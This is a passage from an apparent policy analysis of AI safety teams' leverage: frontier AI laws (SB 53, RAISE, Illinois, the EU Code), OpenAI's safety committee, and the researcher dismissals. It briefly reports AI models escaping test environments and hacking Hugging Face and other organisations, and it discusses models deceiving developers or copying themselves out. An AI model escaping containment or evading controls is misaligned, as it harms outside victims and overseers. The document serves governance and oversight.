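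This evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI's leaders followed the safety staff's advice or acted on their own because the break-in frightened them. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said it had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do. Either nobody had asked for monitoring beforehand or the request had failed. Compliance staff told the OECD about similar timing in corruption cases, where executives became more supportive once they had seen the damage.

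Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. The pause is evidence that a company can forgo revenue without a legal order, but weak evidence that a safety team can make a reluctant chief executive do so.

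Some smaller promises have also been kept. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards that matched all the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached this target in October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic set the target and graded the result itself, but a public deadline still gives a safety team something to cite when it asks for engineers.

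### What keeps the promises alive

Without a legal penalty, a safety team must rely on executives who share its aims or on the other losses a company suffers if it ignores the team (R in the earlier inequality).

When researchers are scarce, the threat of resignations can make R large. In the invented example, R was $30 million against a gain of $100 million. If ten researchers would also resign, and each would cost $10 million to replace, R would rise to $130 million and the executive would wait. But staff can carry out this threat only once. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, which strengthened a competitor but left his former colleagues with one fewer senior ally.

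Hiring can also spread good practices between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to explain why to the companies they had turned down. After a few had done so, he writes, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an interest in presenting it as the company others imitate, and he gives no figures. The mechanism also works better for practices that recruits and customers can see, such as publishing a risk report, than for internal decisions they can't easily see, such as an executive overruling the safety team.

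The founders' beliefs probably matter more. Amodei writes that he worried about AI's risks years before he helped found Anthropic, and that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. A safety team under a founder who shares its aims may need no veto, but its authority lasts only as long as the founder stays in his job and still shares those aims. That authority is weakest when the team and the founder disagree about how dangerous a model is. Amodei also thinks that stopping AI development would be wrong, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. A safety team that recommended a long halt would therefore have to overcome his view of the mission as well as the commercial cost.

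Competition works against all of these supports, because a company has more to lose from each week of delay when a rival is about to release a model. Amodei calls the resulting race to the bottom very real. He thinks good examples can counteract it, but in his essay he also calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI can advance.

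## What do the binding AI laws give safety teams?

Some of what Amodei asks for is already law. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and since August the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's AI Act against developers of the most capable models. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws gives a safety team a veto, but all four create duties that the team can cite when an executive wants to skip a test or withhold a result.

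### California: a published promise becomes a duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. An executive who skips a review promised in the framework therefore exposes the company to a penalty of up to $1 million, whereas under a voluntary framework she would only have broken a promise.

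The framework SB 53 requires must describe how the company reviews test results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators and the internal governance that puts the process into practice. But SB 53 leaves the content to the company. It doesn't require a safety team, let alone an independent one. A framework under which the chief executive reads a summary and decides alone would probably satisfy the law.

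When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outsiders were involved. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

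Employees who assess or manage these risks can also report a danger or violation anonymously, and the company must update them monthly on its investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for reports that accuse them personally. A channel like this could have helped the compliance officer at the $1 billion bank, whose board read only the managers' summaries. But the channel is for reports of serious danger or lawbreaking, and most disputes between a safety team and a product team are about whether the evidence is good enough yet.

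A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. The definition of an incident is narrow, covering deaths and injuries from stolen models or loss of control, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI in that way.

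Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, and SB 53 gives nobody the power to stop a release. If a developer finds a way to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power than the law's threshold, that model is not a "frontier model", and the developer's safety team can't use these duties to slow its release.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the act's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical to California's. Developers have 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days in California, so safety staff will have to judge quickly whether an event qualifies.

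The larger difference is that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law and can write further rules. Government Technology reports that the office will also assess large developers and publish a report every year. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it can recognize a weak compliance function, but it will need people who can interpret AI model tests. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the department also has broad enforcement authority. Government Technology, writing before the final amendments, said the attorney general could sue. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

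The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's general whistleblower law still protects staff in New York who report to a supervisor or a public body, but they don't have California's quarterly process for bringing reports to directors.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the law requires screening for conflicts of interest and publication of the report. The duty to have a framework also seems to start later than the rest of the law, since Wilson Sonsini places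 it in the same second phase as the audits.

An Illinois auditor could compare the safety staff's written advice with what executives decided, which no outsider does now. Whether the auditor can do this depends on what the company promises in its framework. The auditor can ask for the safety team's reviews if the company promises that the team will review every release, but has little to check if the company promises only to "consider relevant input".

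California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents these parts of the Illinois law as an advance on California. The audit is the new part of the Illinois law.

### Could Congress override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and both the White House and AI companies have pressed for national rules. When New York passed its law in December 2025, a new executive order threatened to withhold broadband money from states that did not comply with its limits on AI regulation, according to Government Technology. In June 2026, while Representatives Obernolte and Trahan were circulating a draft Great American AI Act, OpenAI proposed a national law that copies the main state ones, an approach that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance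 of Frontier AI* calls "reverse federalism". OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) also proposes strengthening CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models.

Anthropic has drafted a bill too. Politico published it in October, and The Next Web reported that it would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws because it was not precise enough.

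None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The effect on safety teams would depend largely on which state provisions a national law kept. A law that kept the public reporting requirements but dropped the whistleblower rules and the Illinois audits would make safety teams much weaker, even though the public would be about as well informed. But even a narrow national power to block a release would be more than any of the three states has.

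### The European Union: duties about the team itself

The AI Act applies its safety rules to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the EU's AI Office grants a waiver. Developers can comply by following a code of practice. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to find another way to show that it complies.

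The Code covers how a company should organise its safety work in much more detail than the American laws do. It separates the responsibilities for overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them and giving assurance that the process works, which is close to the three lines of defence model. A signatory can satisfy the monitoring part by appointing a senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development. Anthropic's chief science officer, who took the comparable post under its voluntary policy in 2024, would not easily fit that description.

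Kodama and Chen also list commitments on risk culture. Signatories must let staff challenge decisions about risk, keep channels open for concerns, give the risk team enough resources, and keep its members independent and rewarded for estimating risk correctly. These standards are vague, and Bamberger and Mulligan found that privacy officers gained most from vague standards when an active regulator enforced them. If the AI Office never asks how a company rewards its risk staff, the company will only need a sentence about it in a policy document.

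Other parts of the Code are specific enough for a junior employee to cite:

- **Time.** The Code recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release. The safety team in the opening example had two weeks.
- **Access.** Evaluators should have enough staff and computing power, and access to a version of the model with few safeguards where one exists and security allows it.
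- **Outsiders.** Independent evaluators must test each new model unless it is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed.
- **Incidents.** Signatories have two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

The 20 days are the closest thing to a waiting period in any of these laws. They are only recommended, but an executive who ignores them may have to explain why to the AI Office.

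OpenAI has made the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight under the Code. This raises the same doubt about independence as the online platforms' European subsidiaries do.

| Law | In force | Special whistleblower protection | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Yes, with quarterly reports to directors | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Assessments by a state office |
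| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yes, with quarterly reports to directors | Yearly independent audit |
| EU, AI Act and Code | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Yes | Independent evaluators for most new models |

### What the fines are worth

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The earlier inequality, in which the executive waits only if p × F + R > G, used California's smaller fine of $1 million.

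Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, a new model would raise its revenue by 5%, and half of the extra revenue would be profit. Releasing the model four weeks early is then worth

G = $20 billion × 5% × 50% × 4/52

or about $38 million. California's maximum penalty is 2.6% of that, so even an executive who was certain to pay it would release. The EU's maximum would be $600 million, and a 6.4% chance of paying it would cancel the gain. All the inputs are invented, so the table varies the two that matter most.

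| Weeks early | Rise in revenue | Gain | California's maximum as a share of the gain | Chance of the EU's maximum that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | $38 million | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| 8 | 5% | $77 million | 1.3% | 13% |
| 4 | 20% | $154 million | 0.7% | 26% |
| 8 | 20% | $308 million | 0.3% | 51% |

The last column doesn't depend on the company's size, because the gain and the EU's fine both grow with revenue. California's maximum fine is the same for every company. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, just below the level at which the main duties begin, the gain in the first row would be about $960,000, so a $1 million fine would just cover it if the fine were sure to be imposed. California's penalty therefore deters the smallest companies it covers the most and has little effect on those with the most capable models.

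The result could change because SB 53 sets its penalty "per violation" but doesn't define how to count them, so a company that broke its framework in many ways might pay several million dollars. A lawsuit by the attorney general would also raise R, because customers and investors would read about it. If R were $30 million, as in the earlier example, California's maximum penalty would still leave the executive in the first row about $7 million ahead, while a 1.4% chance of the EU's maximum would be enough to deter her.

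The EU's maximum fine is also less of a threat than its size suggests. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, and releasing a risky model early isn't in itself a violation. The Commission would have to show that the company had failed to assess or reduce the risk properly.

The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which directly reduces G. If a quarter of the extra sales were in Europe, keeping the model out for 16 weeks would cancel the gain from releasing it four weeks early. A safety team that can credibly warn of such a restriction probably has a stronger argument than one that warns of a fine.

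### Promising less

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework, so specific promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. The law sets no minimum standard for these promises, so a company can weaken them. If the change is material, the company only has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

OpenAI now has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is voluntary and has the High and Critical thresholds. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary under the EU's Code.

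| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Approves the threat models, judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are enough, and recommends what to do | Gives recommendations that inform the written justification for accepting a risk, and may propose changes to the framework |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" work with outsiders if it thinks a release needs deeper testing and good testing is available | OpenAI "may" ask outsiders for input |
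| Internal use | Covers major new agents that only staff use, and the development of models with Critical capabilities | Covers released models, and internal use "in some cases" |
| Most dangerous cyber capabilities | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No rule on stopping development, but no release while the remaining risk is unacceptable |

Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls the newer document a watered-down version of the older one. That is plainly right about stopping development, because both documents describe the same level of cyber capability in nearly the same words, but only the older one requires OpenAI to halt.

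The gap on outside testing is smaller than the critics suggest, because the older promise applies only "when available and feasible". The EU's Code also requires outside evaluators, regardless of OpenAI's own document.

The wording on internal use in OpenAI's newer framework may be a legal problem for the company. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use generally, and mentions a model getting around oversight as one example. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only for that one risk.

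OpenAI (2026) says it keeps two documents because the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the newer document explains how it meets specific legal duties. This explanation is reasonable but limited. The older framework counts only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas the state laws start at 50 casualties or $1 billion. The newer document also covers manipulation, which the older one doesn't, so it isn't weaker in every respect.

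The fine is too small to explain much of this, since an executive who wouldn't delay a release to avoid it shouldn't be expected to rewrite a policy to avoid it either. Lawyers may be reluctant to sign any promise the company might break, and a proven violation could hurt the company in other lawsuits or with European regulators. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the newer framework, while the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the older one.

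The law still partly covers a promise that a company moves into a voluntary document. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI told the public that it was following the Preparedness Framework when it knew it wasn't, the attorney general could sue over the statement, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The newer framework also refers readers to an appendix of the older one for who approves releases, and a court might have to decide whether that reference makes the appendix binding. Even if it does, OpenAI's leaders could bypass the advisory group without violating the appendix.

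Anthropic had made the same split several months earlier, in December 2025, when it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Two leading developers have therefore separated their legally enforceable commitments from their stated intentions, so a safety team needs to know which document a promise is in before citing it.

The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework that Constantin reported will show whether OpenAI puts new promises in its legal framework or only in its voluntary one. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and said OpenAI was working on a framework to codify such practices. If that rule goes into the legal framework, safety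 staff could cite California law when a run continues without the documentation; otherwise, they will have to rely on the leaders who want the run to enforce the rule.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The AP also reported that the researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how they communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about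 the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Whether SB 53 protects such a researcher depends on the answers to three questions.

The special protection for speaking up covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Many safety researchers would qualify, but someone doing more theoretical work might not.

SB 53 protects a disclosure only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the information shows either a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The second condition is the law's most useful addition, because California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees, protects reports of lawbreaking, but a safety researcher may be worried about a danger that breaks no law. Routine technical discussions with an evaluator would usually meet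 neither condition.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues whose work covers these risks and who have the authority to investigate or correct the reported problem. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR. California's general whistleblower law doesn't cover them either, since it protects disclosures to government agencies and to similar people inside the company.

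Talking to METR was probably not a protected disclosure in itself, however serious the subject. But if one of the researchers had also taken a concern to a manager, the law could protect that report, and dismissing the researcher for it could be unlawful. The researcher would have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the researcher anyway, for instance for mishandling information. A court could grant temporary relief while the case continued, and would have to consider whether the dismissal would deter other employees from speaking up. The public accounts don't show whether any of the three made such a report.

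Company staff have no special protection when they answer an outside evaluator's questions, even though SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use such evaluators. Evaluators learn much of what they know from these staff. Companies have good reasons to control what information they share, including details of security flaws and models. A legislature could allow for that by protecting only disclosures to evaluators who already work with the company under a confidentiality agreement.

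Europe's rules have a similar limit. Kodama and Chen explain that the Code's signatories promise not to retaliate against people who report serious risks to the authorities, and that since August 2026 employees with contracts under EU law have had enforceable protection. The AI Office runs an online tool for such reports. A researcher in San Francisco who is unsure whether it is safe to tell an evaluator would do better to see a lawyer, then go to the attorney general or a manager, before telling the evaluator.

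### Enforcement so far

These laws appear to have led to no public penalties by early December 2026. Two are not yet in force, so the enforcement record consists of one allegation in California and the first moves in Brussels.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as having High cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by not putting in place the safeguards its Preparedness Framework requires at that level. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

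The wording of the Preparedness Framework partly supports each side. It requires safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capability, and sets no other condition for when that requirement applies. But the accompanying description of the risk refers to models that can also act on their own for long periods. OpenAI read the two together and said the safeguards were needed only for a model with both abilities. Not For Private Gain still listed the episode in September as a reason to doubt OpenAI's compliance, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

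The Frontier Governance Framework, published three months later, has no such requirement for internal use, so a critic making the same complaint about a newer model would have to cite another clause. There is no public evidence that OpenAI left the requirement out because of the dispute, but the omission affects a safety team the same way whatever the reason.

California should publish its first official figures in 2027, when the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services begin annual reports on whistleblower disclosures and safety incidents. Because the reports will be anonymized and aggregated, they may show whether staff use the new channels, but not whether executives at a particular company listened.

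Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

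The companies may have a defence, because some lawyers argue that a research exemption covers this kind of testing. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen reproduce, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. On that reading, the Commission could do little about what a company does with an unreleased model. Supporters of a broader reading of the Act can point to the Code, which directs signatories to guard against a model copying itself out of the company and allows for stricter security as development proceeds.

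Under the narrow reading, European law would help a safety team least during testing, when the team is most likely to find a danger and the company can still fix it cheaply. Under the broad reading, the Commission could ask who approved the tests, what the safety staff had advised, and whether anyone overruled that advice.

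## Did state attorneys general give OpenAI's safety committee real power?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware already have the right to ask OpenAI questions of this kind. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to California's attorney general every quarter, and the company must tell Delaware's in advance about significant changes to its governance. Both officials won these rights in October 2025, while negotiating over OpenAI's corporate restructuring. They also obtained promises about its Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors who can stop a model's release. OpenAI had created the committee on its own in 2024, so the case is close to a direct test of what public backing adds to an internal safety body.

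### What the two states obtained

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a for-profit subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed to separate the two. A public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, would run the business, while the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health and education. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder.

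The attorneys general could object because states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After both attorneys general intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. When the restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company and Microsoft held about 27%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Employees and other investors held the rest.

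In return for not objecting, the officials obtained about 20 commitments. The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) includes four that bear directly on the committee:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over what the company does on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
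- Its chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend that board's meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- When the company's directors decide safety and security questions, they may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.

The committee's power to act below the thresholds would matter in the example of the model that sometimes exceeds its permissions. That model might not reach any threshold in the company's safety framework, so the executive could fairly say the framework lets her release it. The committee could still give the safety team its eight weeks.

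Neither state obtained a veto of its own. OpenAI must tell California before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the agreement sets no minimum notice period. It does require 21 days' notice of a change of control or a change to the company's mission. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute.

The agreement sets no fine either. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could also step in if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because the directors would be breaching their duty to the charity. But an executive can release a model in a day, months before a lawsuit would be decided.

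### What the committee could already do

OpenAI's board formed the committee in May 2024, the same month the leaders of the superalignment team resigned. The committee changed twice in the next year and a half.

| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor | Zico Kolter | Kolter, who may not sit on the company's board |
| Sam Altman, the chief executive | A member | Not among the named members | No rule in California's agreement, which restricts only the chair |
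| Power over releases | Makes recommendations to the full board | Can delay a release, along with the full board | Can halt a release or require safeguards, whatever the thresholds allow |
| Who can weaken the committee | The board | The board | The board, after notifying California |

The first column follows OpenAI (2024), in which the company gave the committee 90 days to make recommendations. One recommendation was to make the committee more independent. The Verge's *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* reported that company leaders would brief the new version of the committee on safety tests before major releases. The Decoder listed its members as Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer.

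The committee's power to delay releases therefore predates anything the attorneys general obtained by 13 months. California's agreement reflects this in its wording that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt a release. The states mostly added protections: a contract, a chair with no seat on the company's board, a duty to put the mission first, and a requirement to notify an official of changes.

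The result looks more impressive compared with OpenAI's December 2024 plan, which would have stripped the nonprofit of any say over safety. That is probably the fairer comparison, because OpenAI had announced the plan and dropped it only after the attorneys general intervened. OpenAI was also under pressure from Elon Musk's lawsuit and several campaign groups, so the attorneys general don't deserve all the credit.

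Outsiders still can't tell how far the committee's power extends. For the details, California's agreement refers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024, which OpenAI has not published. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is older than the agreement and doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a release.

### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from the trial in which Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its original purpose in order to make money. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*).

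A September 2026 report from Not For Private Gain, written by opponents of the restructuring, quotes more of the transcript. Kolter said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, and that this had also delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, and even the critics rate OpenAI as compliant on this commitment. But OpenAI's defence also benefited from showing that the nonprofit was supervising the business. The court eventually dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but it was not deciding how well the committee works.

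The public accounts don't include the dates of the two requests, the models involved, or the length of the delays. When Kolter testified, the committee had held its power for about 20 months, roughly two-thirds of them before the agreements. Both requests may therefore have come before the committee had any outside backing. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because the committee may have asked only for delays that executives were ready to accept.

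The informal delays may be stronger evidence of the committee's power, because a request for data can hold up a model only if the release has to wait for the committee's answer. Executives could ignore such a request at a company that releases models unless somebody proves they are dangerous, but OpenAI's executives apparently had to supply the data or wait. A safety team that wants more time for testing would benefit if the committee asked for the results of the extra tests.

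OpenAI's later delays are harder to credit to anyone. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the August slowdown as required by the company's framework. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it withheld in September, "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra, according to a TechCrunch report that appeared in Ukrainian as Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, so it may have had a part in the September decision.

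### Who knew before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over about two months, employees made the decisions that mattered, which were whether to keep testing and how closely to monitor it, not whether to release a model.

Not For Private Gain pieces together the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures, a conference talk and press reports:

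- In May a team at OpenAI noticed the models behaving in an unexpected way but did not understand what it meant.
- On 27 June staff who were looking into suspicious activity traced it to the tests. They advised that stopping the tests "was not required".
- On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI made a repair and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
- After the break-in, about a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police.

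OpenAI's staff had at least two clear chances to stop, on 27 June and before the restart on 7 July. The critics call the break-in foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to say afterwards, since people who run security tests see a lot of odd behaviour that comes to nothing, but the crash was obvious.

It is unknown whether anyone told the committee. It can't have heard about the break-in while it was happening, because OpenAI didn't know. It could have heard about the warnings in May and June, or about the crash. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by the second week of September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his views. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, which gave the committee a role after the fact.

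California's agreement would not necessarily have brought the warnings to Kolter. It entitles him to whatever safety information the company's board receives, but that clause gives him no right to information that managers do not give the board. The committee may also oversee how OpenAI develops models, so it could presumably have demanded a report on the tests or required better monitoring, but it would first have needed a reason to ask.

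The committee's routine centers on releases, when executives brief it on finished results. The break-in happened earlier, while OpenAI was still testing its models' capabilities. Part-time directors can't supervise every test, and three days in July would have been very little time to convene them. A standing rule might work better. For example, if models escape their restrictions, the rule could bar tests from resuming until someone who answers to the committee agrees.

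OpenAI has since added safeguards for this stage. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate measures for containing models during research and for monitoring those that only its staff use. If these measures work, they make a repeat less likely, but they are the company's own controls and don't give the committee any new source of information.

### Staff, money and overlapping boards

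The committee depends on other people's safety work. Kolter told the court that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, in teams that run tests, train models to behave well and investigate problems. They all work for the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company, although it has hired people to give away money.

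Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave some support to this concern at the trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that the company does the research and "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was about research, not oversight, so his answer doesn't establish that nobody helps the committee. Still, a director who can halt a release needs someone to read the test results who doesn't report to the executive who wants the release.

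The nonprofit has the means to fix this. Under California's agreement, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff, services and access to technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides, which gives the nonprofit a stronger claim on company resources than most compliance officers have.

But almost all the directors who would make the demand would also receive it. At the restructuring, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI says it chose this arrangement to avoid fragmented governance and ensure that the mission and commercial success advance together. The critics reply that even conscientious directors will struggle to keep the two sets of duties apart. The attorneys general evidently saw this problem, since they required yearly training on it.

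Two more directors, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both run banks, so they should understand what a risk committee does. Their companies are also OpenAI customers, which Not For Private Gain considers a possible conflict of interest.

Investors also have some power over the directors. Shareholders can dismiss members of the company's board by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. If votes matched the ownership figures of October 2025, the nonprofit could not have blocked a dismissal with its 26% alone, but about nine-tenths of the other shares would have had to support it. A dismissed director would lose the seat on the company's board but keep the one on the nonprofit's board, where the committee sits. Shareholders therefore can't remove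 the committee directly, and they have no power over Kolter at all.

The nonprofit's wealth may be a stronger pressure. Its stake in OpenAI was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a delay that lowered the company's value by 1% would cost the nonprofit about $2 billion. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Critics worry that this gives the committee a reason to prefer speed. The directors are not allowed to let shareholders' interests influence a safety decision, but the nonprofit is itself a shareholder, and they could tell themselves that its money serves the mission.

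### A second outsider on the committee

The agreements gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, announced that he was joining that board and the safety committee. The OpenAI Foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, as Kolter does.

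Whether this meets the late-October deadline depends on which state's wording applies. Delaware asked for at least two nonprofit directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. Christiano and Kolter satisfy that. California asked that at least one "current" nonprofit director, besides the chair, serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means someone already on the board in October 2025, a newcomer doesn't count. OpenAI's description of a director who would "transition" fits that reading. The announcement does not mention the deadline. California would gain little by insisting on the strict reading, since a newcomer with no ties to the company's board is more independent than a director who has just left it.

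Christiano also brings knowledge the committee needs. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since evaluated advanced models for the US government. In his government job, he will stay out of model evaluations and anything concerning OpenAI. Experienced members seemed to help banks' risk committees too.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15% within three, while stressing that these are subjective guesses. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. With Christiano on the board, a safety researcher who disagrees with an executive has at least one director likely to follow the technical argument and take it seriously.

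Nothing in California's agreement lets an employee bring a concern to the committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, raised theirs publicly in a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed first to the committee and then to two other advisory bodies. The committee's response would be good evidence of whether it is independent of management, because the complaint concerns how managers treated the staff the committee relies on for information.

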